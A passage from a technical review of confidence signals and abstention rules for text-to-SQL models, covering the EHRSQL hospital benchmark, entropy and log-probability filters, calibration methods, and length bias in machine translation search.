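Kim and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise unanswerable questions from examples. On the development set, which is the competition's validation set of 1,163 questions, they compared three ways of filtering the same fine-tuned GPT-3.5:

| Filter | RS(0) | RS(10) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 90.28 | 12.89 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 classifier | 88.05 | 27.86 | 70 |
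| ProbGate, refusing 387 | 85.30 | 75.84 | 11 |

Without a penalty, the classifiers score higher. Kim and colleagues attribute the classifiers' poor RS(10) to the heavy penalty and to the difference between the training data and the rest of the data. The second reason is plausible because the classifiers trained on at most 450 unanswerable examples, none of them of the newly added kinds.

But, like the word filter, a classifier that reads only the question cannot detect a wrong query. On the test set, the same query writer made 76 mistakes on answerable questions. A perfect classifier would have refused all 233 unanswerable questions, let those 76 mistakes through, and scored (858 + 233 − 760)/1,167, or 28.4 on the usual scale. The GPT-3.5 classifier already scored 27.86 on the development set, so better training data could have helped only a little. A signal from the query itself can catch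 both unanswerable questions and wrong queries for answerable ones.

The T5 results support the same conclusion. When a larger T5 model generated the queries, a maximum-entropy filter scored 44.54, a classifier scored −27.34, and the two together scored 44.37. Adding the classifier to the entropy filter removed two wrong answers but lost 22 correct decisions. Kim and colleagues did not test maximum entropy and ProbGate on the same query-generating model, so their results cannot show whether the ten least certain tokens are a better signal than the single most uncertain position.

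The signal also depends on fine-tuning. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the answerable questions in 70 percent of the training set and compared log-probabilities on the other 30 percent. Queries for unanswerable questions had visibly lower log-probabilities. Without fine-tuning, the two groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. ProbGate would probably work much less well for a hospital that uses a general model without training it on the hospital's own database.

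### The winning team's filters

The winners, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*, used the same GPT-3.5 model but trained it to refuse, fine-tuning it on all 5,124 training questions with "null" as the correct output for the unanswerable ones. The prompt listed the tables and columns and included instructions on when to write "null". They then did a round of self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They ran the model on the unlabelled development and test questions, added those it had answered with "null" to the training data, and fine-tuned again.

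Two filters followed. One refuses the queries with the highest maximum entropy, again by rank. On the development set, Jo and colleagues set it to the top 7 percent. The other runs each query and refuses it if it fails or returns nothing. They report the effect of the filters on the development set:

| Filters | RS(0) | RS(10) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.82 | −69.94 | 175 |
| Execution | 93.98 | 85.38 | 10 |
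| Execution and maximum entropy | 90.37 | 88.65 | 2 |

Jo and colleagues' execution filter seems to provide nearly all the benefit of filtering, whereas ProbGate's execution check removed only six wrong answers. This is partly because ProbGate applied its probability filter first, while Jo and colleagues list execution first. A bad query that both filters would catch is credited to whichever comes first, so neither table shows how much each filter would achieve alone.

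Their execution filter is also stricter because it refuses queries that return empty results. This catches many queries for information the database does not record, but it would also refuse a correct query when no records match. If a nurse asks which antibiotics a patient received this week, for example, an empty list may be the correct answer. No execution check would have caught the venous catheter query from the first EHRSQL experiments, which ran without error.

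The entropy filter removed eight of the ten remaining wrong answers, but it also removed 42 correct decisions. This improves the score at a penalty of ten but lowers it slightly at a penalty of five, from 89.68 to 89.51.

Jo and colleagues present self-training as their main contribution but report no experiment without it. The only clear gain outside the filters came from telling the model about unanswerable questions in the prompt, which raised RS(10) from 77.82 to 88.65. Without filters, the model still wrote queries for at least 153 of the 232 unanswerable development questions, judging by how many more correct decisions the execution filter produced. If this was the self-trained model, as the layout of the experiment implies, it still failed to abstain on most unanswerable questions after self-training. The organisers say that training on the test questions seems effective on a fixed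 benchmark but may not suit a live system. A hospital could still retrain each month on the questions it has already received.

On the test set, the winners scored 81.32 with eight wrong answers, and the second- and third-placed teams each gave nine. The winners' lead over ProbGate came mostly from 73 additional correct decisions, because they refused 130 answerable questions while ProbGate refused 202. Every finishing team still had a negative RS(N), since one wrong answer is enough to make that score negative.

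### Which tokens to count, and how to combine them

Kim and colleagues dropped keywords and averaged ten tokens to score well in one competition. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) later tested similar choices more systematically on general databases, comparing three sets of tokens on Spider and BIRD. The first set includes every token, and the second includes only table names, column names and values. The third, called SQL-aware, excludes tokens that cannot affect the result, such as extra brackets or the optional word `INNER`. It also adds together the probabilities of equivalent forms, such as `select` and `SELECT`.

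They combined the token probabilities either by averaging or by multiplying. These are the AUROC values for separating right from wrong queries with GPT-3.5:

| Tokens counted | Spider, average | Spider, product | BIRD, average | BIRD, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Names and values | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SQL-aware | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The SQL-aware set has the best result on both benchmarks for all four models tested. Its advantage comes mostly from excluding irrelevant tokens and merging upper and lower case. For example, GPT-3.5 gave `SELECT` a probability of only 0.20 in a correct query for a simple question about comments on a website. A low probability on the first word of a query may only mean that the model was unsure how to begin its reply. This supports ProbGate's decision to drop keywords, at least for models without fine-tuning.

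Multiplying token probabilities works better on Spider, and averaging them works better on BIRD, for every model and every set of tokens. Entezari Maleki and colleagues attribute this to query length, because BIRD queries are usually longer. A 100-token query with every token at 0.99 has a product of 0.37, which is lower than the 0.41 of a 20-token query with one token at 0.5 and the rest at 0.99.

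This explanation does not fit the results in *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024), where the product did better on both benchmarks. With token probabilities from Llama 8B, its AUROC was 0.79 on Spider and 0.75 on BIRD. The geometric mean, which ranks queries in the same order as the length-normalised beam score, reached 0.62 and 0.70. Longer queries give a model more chances to make a mistake, so penalising length may help a score identify wrong queries. Ramachandran and Sarawagi rank the lowest token probability second overall, but on BIRD it did worse than the geometric mean with three of the four models that supplied probabilities. No score is best in every case, so a designer should compare them on labelled questions from the database in use.

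On BIRD, part of the performance again comes from executing the queries rather than from the token scores. In an extended version, *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025), the best BIRD result with GPT-3.5 falls from 0.79 to 0.68 without execution feedback. Execution consistency, the share of sampled queries that return the same result, nearly matches the lower figure at 0.67 and needs no token probabilities. On Spider, execution feedback makes hardly any difference.

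The same extended version includes a query meant to count the under-age patients examined from 1990 to 1993. The query requires the current year minus 1993 to be less than 3, which has been false since 1996, so it always counts zero patients. Its SQL-aware score is 0.98, higher than the 0.87 from all tokens, and it is labeled correct. Either the reference query also returns zero or the label is wrong. In both cases, the query misinterprets the question despite a score that indicates near certainty.

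All the questions in Spider and BIRD are answerable, so these comparisons test how well wrong queries can be detected. They don't show which tokens best indicate that the database lacks the requested information. Neither study tested the average of the ten least certain tokens.

### When the interface returns only some probabilities

ProbGate needs only the log-probability of each token the model wrote, so it works equally well if an interface returns no alternative tokens. Somov and Tutubalina cite it as a precedent for using log-probabilities with a GPT model, although they average over all tokens instead of the lowest ten. Maximum entropy also requires the probabilities of alternative tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 alternatives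 per position in 2025. The entropies that Jo and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 must therefore be approximations.

The approximation is very good at most positions. Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001 in 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model. But the maximum entropy depends on the most uncertain position in a query, and a median provides little information about that position.

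Suppose an interface returns the five most likely candidates, each with a probability of 0.04. The other 80 percent must be spread over at least 20 more tokens, so the true entropy is at least 3.22 nats. Adding up the entropy terms for the five visible tokens gives 0.64 nats, less than for two equally likely tokens. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 gives 1.61 nats, the maximum for five candidates. With only one candidate, the rescaled entropy is always zero, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out. The log-probability of the selected token, −3.22, is exact in every case and would show that the model was unsure.

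In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a detector of false or unsupported statements on sequences of log-probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B, using tasks such as summarisation and question answering. Its F1 score fell from 0.670 with 20 candidate tokens per position to 0.635 with five and 0.593 with one. The detector therefore kept most of its F1 score with a single candidate, though a detector trained for SQL might behave differently.

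Some newer models return no log-probabilities. In the 2026 thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Anthropic lists the log-probability field as ignored in its OpenAI-compatible interface. A hospital that wants these signals may have to run an open-weight model itself, which gives it the full probability distribution at every token position.

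Otherwise it has to rely on the outputs. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends execution consistency when a system needs high assurance and can handle the extra queries. Comparing the sampled queries without running them, for instance by checking whether they use the same tables and columns, uses less computation.

The simplest option is to let the model decide whether to refuse. *M3* (2025), a system that connects conversational models to clinical databases, tested this with gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, on 100 unanswerable questions from the competition. The model abstained on 69, answered 15 from general knowledge, and for the other 16 ran a query and misrepresented the data.

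## Confidence scores under changed databases and query structures

In most of the hospital experiments, the model queried a database it had been trained on, largely with query templates from its training data. That changes when a hospital connects a new database or its staff start asking more complicated questions. Somov and Tutubalina tested how well entropy and log-probability still detect wrong queries after such changes.

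### Four test conditions

| Condition | What differs from training |
|---|---|
| New databases | The test questions concern databases that do not occur in training |
| New templates | The databases are the same, but the queries have new structures |
| Longer queries | The databases are the same, but the queries are longer than any in training |
| EHRSQL | The hospital database is the same, but some questions are unanswerable |

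The first three conditions use PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider that reduces the number of queries returning an empty result from 1,665 to 231. This matters because a wrong query that returns nothing counts as correct if the reference query also returns nothing.

Somov and Tutubalina find a query's template by replacing its tables, columns and values with placeholders. For example, `select name from singer where age > 30` and `select title from film where length > 90` have the same template, so they must be on the same side of the split. A model that passes this test has combined familiar pieces of SQL in a new way.

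Somov and Tutubalina (2023) had already built the split for longer queries in *Shifted PAUQ*. They sorted the templates by length, put the longest in the test set, and removed test queries containing tokens that never occur in training. The average template has 15 tokens in training and 42 in the test set. T5-base generated correct queries for 45 percent of the questions on the ordinary split, but only 8 percent on this one.

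The 2025 paper describes its hospital data as the original EHRSQL split, in which Lee and colleagues made 33 percent of the test questions unanswerable. T5-3B could not have reached its reported accuracy of 71.2 percent on that split, since at most 67 percent of the questions have a correct query. That accuracy is consistent with the 2024 competition data, where 20 percent of the test questions are unanswerable. The competition also left some templates out of the training data, so the EHRSQL condition probably contains a few new query structures too.

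### Five models and two scores

Four of the five models are fine-tuned and use maximum entropy: T5-large, T5-3B, and two versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Somov and Tutubalina trained all the weights of one Llama version and fine-tuned the other with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

The fifth system, DAIL-SQL, uses GPT-4 without fine-tuning. It finds the five training questions most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt with their queries. Its score is the mean log-probability of all generated tokens.

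The paper prints the entropy formula without its leading minus sign, which changes the token that determines the score. For a query with token entropies of 0.01, 0.02 and 1.08 nats, the correct formula gives a maximum of 1.08, from the least certain token. Without the minus sign, all three values are negative and the maximum is −0.01, from the most certain token. The paper's text says the score should come from the least certain token, so the missing sign is presumably a slip. The paper also states that the system answers when the score is at or above the threshold, which is right for log-probability but backwards for entropy.

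### Three ways to turn a score into a refusal

Somov and Tutubalina randomly split each test set in two. They fitted the refusal rule on one part and measured its performance on the other, so the fitting data included scores from the new databases or templates.

The simplest rule is a threshold, for which they cite TrustSQL. The second is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an error from the score u:

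$$P(\text{error} \mid u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 u)}}$$

Fitting sets θ₀ and θ₁ to maximize the probability of the observed right and wrong outputs. The system refuses when the estimated probability is above 0.5. For instance, with θ₀ = −2 and θ₁ = 10, it refuses when the score is above 0.2 nats. Logistic regression on a single score is therefore another way to choose a threshold.

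The third rule fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores, with one bell curve for correct queries and one for errors. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each score is to belong to each curve and using those estimates to recalculate the curves' weights, means and spreads. The system refuses a query if its score is more likely to belong to the error curve.

Suppose the correct curve has a weight of 0.7, a mean of 0.05 nats and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the error curve has a weight of 0.3, a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.50. A score of about 0.19 nats is equally likely to come from either curve, so the system refuses inputs that score higher. A boundary halfway between the means, as in the clustering rule from the first EHRSQL experiments, would be at 0.43. The mixture's boundary is lower because the correct scores are tightly packed,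 so a score of 0.3 would be very unusual among them.

Expectation-maximisation doesn't require labels showing which queries are right. Like K-means, it finds two groups in any set of scores, and someone still has to decide which group represents the errors.

### How many correct queries the refusals cost

With the mixture, T5-large catches 70.5 percent of the errors on EHRSQL, with a reported false discovery rate of 0.034. On new templates it catches 62.4 percent, with a rate of 0.461. The paper is inconsistent about what this rate means, so it is unclear how bad the second result is.

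The paper defines the false discovery rate as one minus precision, which would be the share of refused queries that were correct. But it then subtracts this rate from the model's accuracy to get the share of questions that still receive a right answer. The subtraction only makes sense if the rate is the number of correct queries that were refused divided by the total number of questions.

The second reading, a share of all questions, fits the table better. For Llama 3 with LoRA on new templates, accuracy and the false discovery rate are both 0.673, although the system let through 4 percent of the errors and so did not refuse every query. If the rate is a share of all questions, the match means that the system refused every correct query. If it is one minus precision, the proportion of correct queries among those refused would have to equal the proportion in the whole test set to three decimals.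 The two figures also match for the fully fine-tuned Llama with logistic regression, which makes coincidence less likely.

The next table uses the second reading and divides the rate by the model's accuracy. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong queries refused, then the percentage of correct queries refused. A good rule has a high first number and a low second one.

| Model | New databases | New templates | Longer queries | EHRSQL |
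|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 80 / 34 | 62 / 67 | 83 / 83 | 71 / 5 |
| T5-3B | 82 / 63 | 61 / 45 | 85 / 60 | 92 / 12 |
| Llama 3, all weights trained | 76 / 61 | 91 / 75 | 88 / 95 | 69 / 20 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 66 / 52 | 96 / 100 | 93 / 90 | 55 / 63 |
| GPT-4 with DAIL-SQL | 98 / 75 | 87 / 98 | 85 / 96 | 79 / 19 |

On EHRSQL, four of the five systems refuse a far larger share of their wrong queries than of their correct ones. On new templates and longer queries, the two shares are often close, and in five of the ten cases the system refuses a larger share of its correct queries. Under the paper's own definition of the rate, T5-large would lose 24 percent of its correct queries on new templates and 1 percent on EHRSQL, so new templates would still be much harder.

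GPT-4 writes the most accurate queries for new templates, at 86 percent, but the refusal rule discards nearly all of them. GPT-4 differs from the other models in both its confidence signal and its lack of fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that mean log-probability is a worse signal than maximum entropy.

Somov and Tutubalina report that the mixture reduces risk by about 80 percent on average, counting wrong answers as a share of all questions. A user who receives an answer needs to know how often such answers are right. The next table gives approximate counts per 1,000 questions:

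| Model and test | Accuracy without refusals | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, new databases | 63% | 415 | 75 | 85% |
| T5-large, new templates | 69% | 229 | 117 | 66% |
| T5-large, longer queries | 24% | 43 | 130 | 25% |
| T5-large, EHRSQL | 69% | 654 | 92 | 88% |
| T5-3B, new databases | 71% | 265 | 54 | 83% |
| T5-3B, new templates | 74% | 404 | 103 | 80% |
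| T5-3B, longer queries | 28% | 112 | 106 | 51% |
| T5-3B, EHRSQL | 71% | 626 | 23 | 96% |

On new templates, T5-large filters out 193 of its 310 errors by refusing to answer, but the answers it still gives are slightly less reliable than if it had never refused. On longer queries, its refusals work about as well as refusing five in six questions at random.

New query structures could weaken the signal in two ways. A model may assemble an unfamiliar query correctly but spread probability across several options at some steps, which raises the entropy of a correct answer. It may also force the question into a familiar template and produce the wrong query with low entropy. Unlike detectors based on the model's internal representations, entropy doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly.

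### Failures of the refusal rule

Some of these failures probably come from the refusal rule rather than from the entropies. Somov and Tutubalina trained each fine-tuned model three times, and the results for T5-large on new templates varied widely between runs. The mean share of questions answered correctly was 0.229, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so one run must have returned correct answers to about half of the questions and the other two to far fewer.

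The threshold rule has the same problem with T5-large on EHRSQL, where the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.317. Two runs at 0.675 and one at zero would give almost exactly these figures. The threshold therefore seems to have rejected every correct query in one run and worked well in the other two.

A rule applied in the wrong direction would explain this. For T5-3B on EHRSQL, logistic regression refuses 72 percent of the errors and 2 percent of the correct queries, while the threshold rule refuses 70 percent of the errors and nearly all the correct queries. Both rules apply a cutoff to the same entropy scores, and moving the cutoff without reversing its direction cannot refuse more correct queries and fewer errors. If the threshold rule refused low entropies instead of high ones, it would reject the correct queries and accept the most uncertain errors. The mixture could produce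 the same result if the program used the wrong curve for the errors.

Somov and Tutubalina conclude that the mixture offers the best trade-off. Averaged over all models and conditions, it leaves 25.1 percent of questions with a right answer, compared with 14.5 percent for logistic regression and 14.3 percent for the threshold. However, it catches 79.8 percent of errors, while the other two each catch about 87 percent.

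The low average for logistic regression includes four cases, the two Llama models on new databases and on EHRSQL, in which it refused every query even though most were correct. This can't happen if the regression is fitted correctly, because the average error probability it assigns to its fitting data equals the share of errors there. That share would have been roughly 27 to 36 percent, so it can't assign more than 50 percent to every query. The comparison between rules is therefore weak evidence for the mixture.

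Logistic regression was competitive with the mixture where it worked. For T5-3B on EHRSQL, the mixture prevents about 56 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than logistic regression, but also withholds 69 more right ones. Which method is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

### From entropy to a probability of being right

Somov and Tutubalina compared three ways of converting entropy into the probability that the cost rule uses. MinMax scaling subtracts the smallest entropy in the data and divides by the range. The result is between 0 and 1, but the calculation doesn't use information about which queries were right.

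Platt scaling fits the logistic curve from the previous formula and uses its probability directly, without the 0.5 cut-off. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can take any shape as long as the estimated probability of being right never rises as the entropy rises. The fitting algorithm sorts the queries from lowest to highest entropy and assigns 1 to each right query and 0 to each wrong one. Wherever a higher value follows a lower one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no such pairs remain. If either value is already an average, the new average covers its whole group.

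Here is a made-up set of eight labelled queries:

| Maximum entropy | Result | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | right | 79% | 100% |
| 0.02 | right | 78% | 100% |
| 0.05 | right | 77% | 100% |
| 0.10 | wrong | 75% | 50% |
| 0.20 | right | 71% | 50% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 61% | 50% |
| 0.80 | right | 39% | 50% |
| 1.20 | wrong | 21% | 0% |

Isotonic regression follows the data more closely than Platt scaling, which helps when there are many labelled queries but can overfit when there are few. Here it gives a probability of 100 percent based on three examples. Platt scaling gives less extreme probabilities because all eight queries affect the whole curve, but it can't fit a pattern that doesn't resemble a logistic curve.

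The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(y_j - p_j)^2$$

For query j, y is 1 if the query is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the stated probability that it is right. The paper's formula omits the division by N, but its scores are clearly averages. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. In the example, Platt scaling scores 0.20 and isotonic regression 0.125. Isotonic regression always does at least as well as Platt scaling on the data used to fit it, since it minimises this score over all monotonic curves in the right direction. A fair comparison needs new data, so Somov and Tutubalina used the other part of each test set.

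Their scores below are averages over the four conditions. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracies, is the score a forecaster would get by ignoring the entropy and always stating the model's average accuracy in that condition.

| Model | MinMax | Platt | Isotonic | Average accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.211 |
| T5-3B | 0.170 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.202 |
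| Llama 3, all weights trained | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.199 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4 with DAIL-SQL | 0.239 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.193 |

For T5-3B, isotonic regression lowers the score from 0.170 to 0.106, about half the score from always predicting the average accuracy. For Llama 3 with LoRA, it lowers the score from 0.220 to 0.199, which is hardly better than ignoring the entropy.

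The T5-large result also suggests that the entropies kept some information under the harder conditions, new templates and longer queries. If they had been useless there, the Brier scores would have been about 0.21 and 0.18. The other two conditions would have needed to average about 0.035 for the overall score to be 0.117. Such a nearly perfect average is hard to believe when T5-large misses 29 percent of its errors on EHRSQL.

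Somov and Tutubalina conclude that encoder-decoder models such as T5 are better calibrated than decoder-only models such as Llama. But the models were also trained very differently. On the new-database split, T5 was trained for 7,000 steps with 256 examples each, which is about 200 passes over the 8,800 training questions. Llama was trained for one pass with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA. The difference in calibration could come from the training rather than the architecture.

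### Labels from the new database

Platt scaling and isotonic regression relied on labelled queries from the changed conditions. A hospital that has just connected a new database doesn't have these yet. Even with such labels, Somov and Tutubalina found good calibration only on EHRSQL, not on the three PAUQ splits.

Ramachandran and Sarawagi calibrated the product of the token probabilities using labels from either the tested database or other databases, and accepted queries with a calibrated probability of at least 0.9. On Spider, precision was 86.1 percent and recall 57.3 percent with labels from the tested database, compared with 90.4 and 41.0 percent with labels from other databases. On BIRD, the corresponding figures were 65.1 and 8.7 percent, compared with 72.8 and 2.8 percent. Labels from the tested database therefore let the system return more correct queries, but a smaller share of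 the queries it returned were correct. With either set of labels, precision on BIRD was far below the 90 percent implied by the threshold.

More elaborate error detectors also lose accuracy on new databases. Richardson trained a classifier on the log-probability, the agreement between repeated samples, and numerical representations of the text. Its AUROC fell from 0.768 on databases in its training data to 0.661 on new ones. The AUROC of a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.798 to 0.662. GPT-4o, which judged the queries without training on these examples, reached 0.710 on the new databases.

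Additional signals can still help when labels are available. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) extends Platt scaling with how often parts of the query recur in other outputs for the same question. For T5-3B on Spider, this more than halved the calibration error of ordinary Platt scaling. The same study found that Platt scaling alone lowered the Brier score of Llama 3.1 8B on Spider by 0.17, much more than the 0.004 that Somov and Tutubalina found for Llama 3 with LoRA. One study started from raw output probabilities and the other from rescaled entropies, so a larger improvement does not necessarily mean better final probabilities.

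The labels may also be wrong, because a wrong query can return the expected result on one database by chance. Liu and colleagues compared labels based on one database with stricter ones that require matching results on several databases with the same structure. For four models, the stricter labels raised the measured risk by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points. Neither kind of label was a reliable substitute for human judgement, since on answers where two SQL experts agreed, each kind matched their verdict only 74 to 80 percent of the time.

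### Which errors get through

On EHRSQL, Somov and Tutubalina found that the mixture catches queries for irrelevant questions, which the database cannot answer, more often than wrong queries for valid questions. T5-3B detected both kinds well. The earlier hospital results show the same order. Lee and colleagues' percentile threshold blocked about 80 percent of the answers to unanswerable questions and two thirds of the wrong queries for answerable ones. In the competition, ProbGate's probability filter blocked 97 and 91 percent, respectively.

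A likely reason is that a valid question resembles the training questions even when the model misreads it. If the model confuses the first hospital stay with the last, every token in its query is still familiar. An unanswerable question more often leaves the model without an obvious column to choose. A hospital therefore has to measure wrong queries separately, because a low rate of answers to unanswerable questions doesn't guarantee equally good protection against them.

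Somov and Tutubalina also expected the mixture to assign higher error probabilities to more complicated wrong queries. They plotted its error probability for the two T5 models' wrong queries against the number of SQL tokens and the number of different tables and columns, but found no clear relationship in any of the four conditions. This is surprising, because a longer query has more positions at which the entropy can be high.

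The plots may hide a gradual effect, since the mixture turns most scores into probabilities near 0 or 1. With the two curves from the earlier example, the error probability jumps from 12 percent at 0.15 nats to 99 percent at 0.25 nats. Plotting the entropies directly would test this better. Even so, a designer can't assume that the mixture will catch a wrong query just because it is long, and nested hospital queries are also the hardest for a person to check.

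## High-scoring wrong outputs in machine translation

Some wrong hospital queries passed the threshold because the model gave them a high probability. Translation researchers have studied this problem more closely, partly by finding the output that actually has the highest probability under a model. Their work concerns wrong outputs rather than unanswerable inputs, since almost every sentence has a correct translation. But it tests an assumption behind every beam-score threshold, that higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be right.

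A system can return a bad translation because of a search error or a model error. In a search error, beam search misses the most probable output. In a model error, the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Since beam search keeps only a few partial outputs, one might expect a more thorough search to give better translations.

### The most probable translation is often empty

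Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this with an exact search, which always finds the most probable output. It relies on the fact that every additional token lowers the total log-probability, and works as follows:

1. Run ordinary beam search and use the total log-probability of its output as the bound.
2. Build outputs one token at a time, trying the end token first at every position.
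3. Abandon a partial output as soon as its total falls below the bound, because no continuation can raise it again.
4. When a complete output beats the bound, use its total as the new bound.
5. Stop when no partial outputs remain. The output that set the last bound is the most probable one.

They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

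| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was empty, containing only the end token. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced decent translations only because it failed to find these empty outputs. With a larger and better-trained model, the empty output was still the most probable for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

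Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that a Chinese-to-English model's most probable translation was empty for 57.7 percent of inputs. They also tested general language models on instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of prompts with LLaMA-7B, but for 16 and 7.7 percent with two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Empty outputs pose little danger because a system can easily reject them, but the same bias also favours translations that leave something out. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still only 30 to 50 percent of its length. A reader who doesn't know the source language may not notice that half of the content is missing.

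### Length bias and what normalisation repairs

Yoshida and colleagues give the log-probabilities for a Chinese headline about a bomb that killed four people at a tourist site in Thailand. The table shows the most probable output at several lengths, counting the end token. The last column divides the total by the length, as the beam score does:

| Output | Tokens | Total log-probability | Beam score |
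|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | −7.91 | −7.91 |
| Four people died | 4 | −9.22 | −2.31 |
| A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 10 | −10.63 | −1.06 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 12 | −9.60 | −0.80 |

The empty output has the highest total log-probability, and "Four people died" ranks above both fuller translations. The model gives the empty output a probability of only about 1 in 2,700, but that output still ranks first because the model spreads the remaining probability over a huge number of translations.

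Longer translations are more likely to score below the empty output. If every token had a probability of 0.7, a translation of 22 tokens would have a total log-probability of −7.85, just above the empty output's −7.91. With 23 tokens, the total would be −8.20 and the empty output would rank first. The probability of an empty output falls as the source sentence gets longer, but Yoshida and colleagues found that it falls too slowly to compensate.

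They argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a bad output ranks first only if ε is above one third. If a text has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, a bad output can rank first when ε is only about 10⁻²⁹. A question about a database usually has far fewer correct queries than a sentence has translations, so the most probable query is probably more reliable than the most probable translation. Results from LLaMA-7B fit this pattern, since when its most probable response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact.

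Dividing by length reverses the ranking in the table and puts the fullest translation first. Stahlberg and Byrne tested how much this helps on the 48 percent of their sentences for which the slower exact search was feasible. Normalisation raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, and its outputs went from about a quarter too short to 3 percent too long. Beam search without normalisation scored 37.0, despite its search errors. Normalisation therefore corrects the length, but the outputs with the best normalised scores are no better than those that an imperfect search finds by total log-probability.

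Length normalisation also lets predictable tokens reduce the effect of uncertain ones on the beam score, as in long SQL queries. If a model starts repeating itself, the predictable repeated tokens can therefore raise the score while making the translation worse.

### Copied sentences and the width of the beam

Copies of the source sentence benefit from length normalisation in the same way. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the "translation" was largely a copy of the source in 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the training pairs in two standard datasets. They traced this to errors in collecting text from the web. Their English-to-French model also learned to copy, and the share of copies in its outputs rose from 2.6 percent at beam width 1 to 2.9 percent at width 5 and 3.5 percent at width 20.

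Beam width matters because the probability of copying changes with position. The model gives the first word of a copy a low probability, roughly equal to the share of copies in the training data. After about three copied tokens, the probability that the copying will continue is almost 1. A narrow beam usually drops the copy at the first step, but a wide beam may keep it long enough for its score to recover.

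In a made-up example, a model can output either a copy of the source sentence or a correct translation, each 20 tokens long. The copy's first three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.8, and the rest have 0.99. Its total log-probability is −6.20, and its beam score, the average per token, is −0.31. Every token of the correct translation has a probability of 0.7, which gives a total of −7.13 and a beam score of −0.36. If the system rejects outputs that score below −0.33, it rejects the correct translation it finds with a narrow beam but accepts the copy it finds with a wide one.

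A score threshold is valid only for the beam width at which it was chosen. A wider beam usually finds higher-scoring outputs, so more pass the threshold, and some of the additional ones are copies of the source or truncated translations. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that one English-to-German model's translation quality peaked at a beam width of 10, then fell as outputs became too short. Ott and colleagues found that when copies made up 1 percent of otherwise clean training data, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20.

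ProbGate correctly ranks the copy as less certain than the translation, because its average of the ten least certain tokens is −0.61 for the copy and −0.36 for the translation. Entropy is less useful at the decisive first token, where it is the same for both outputs. A system can also recognise a copy without a confidence signal. Ott and colleagues discarded outputs that shared at least half of their words with the source and also filtered the training data. Together, these changes improved BLEU by 0.5 points and largely removed the harm from wide beams.

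### Detecting hallucinations

Despite these failures, experiments on hallucinations show that the scores have some use for detecting errors. A hallucination here is an output with content that the input does not support.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied token entropy in two related tasks, describing images and turning tables into sentences. For the table task, they compared sentences from the highest, middle and lowest 5 percent of mean entropy. People judged 41.3 percent of the high-entropy sentences faithful to the table, 78.9 percent of the middle group and 99.0 percent of the low-entropy group. Entropy separates the extremes well, but a system that accepted sentences from the middle group would be wrong about one time in five.

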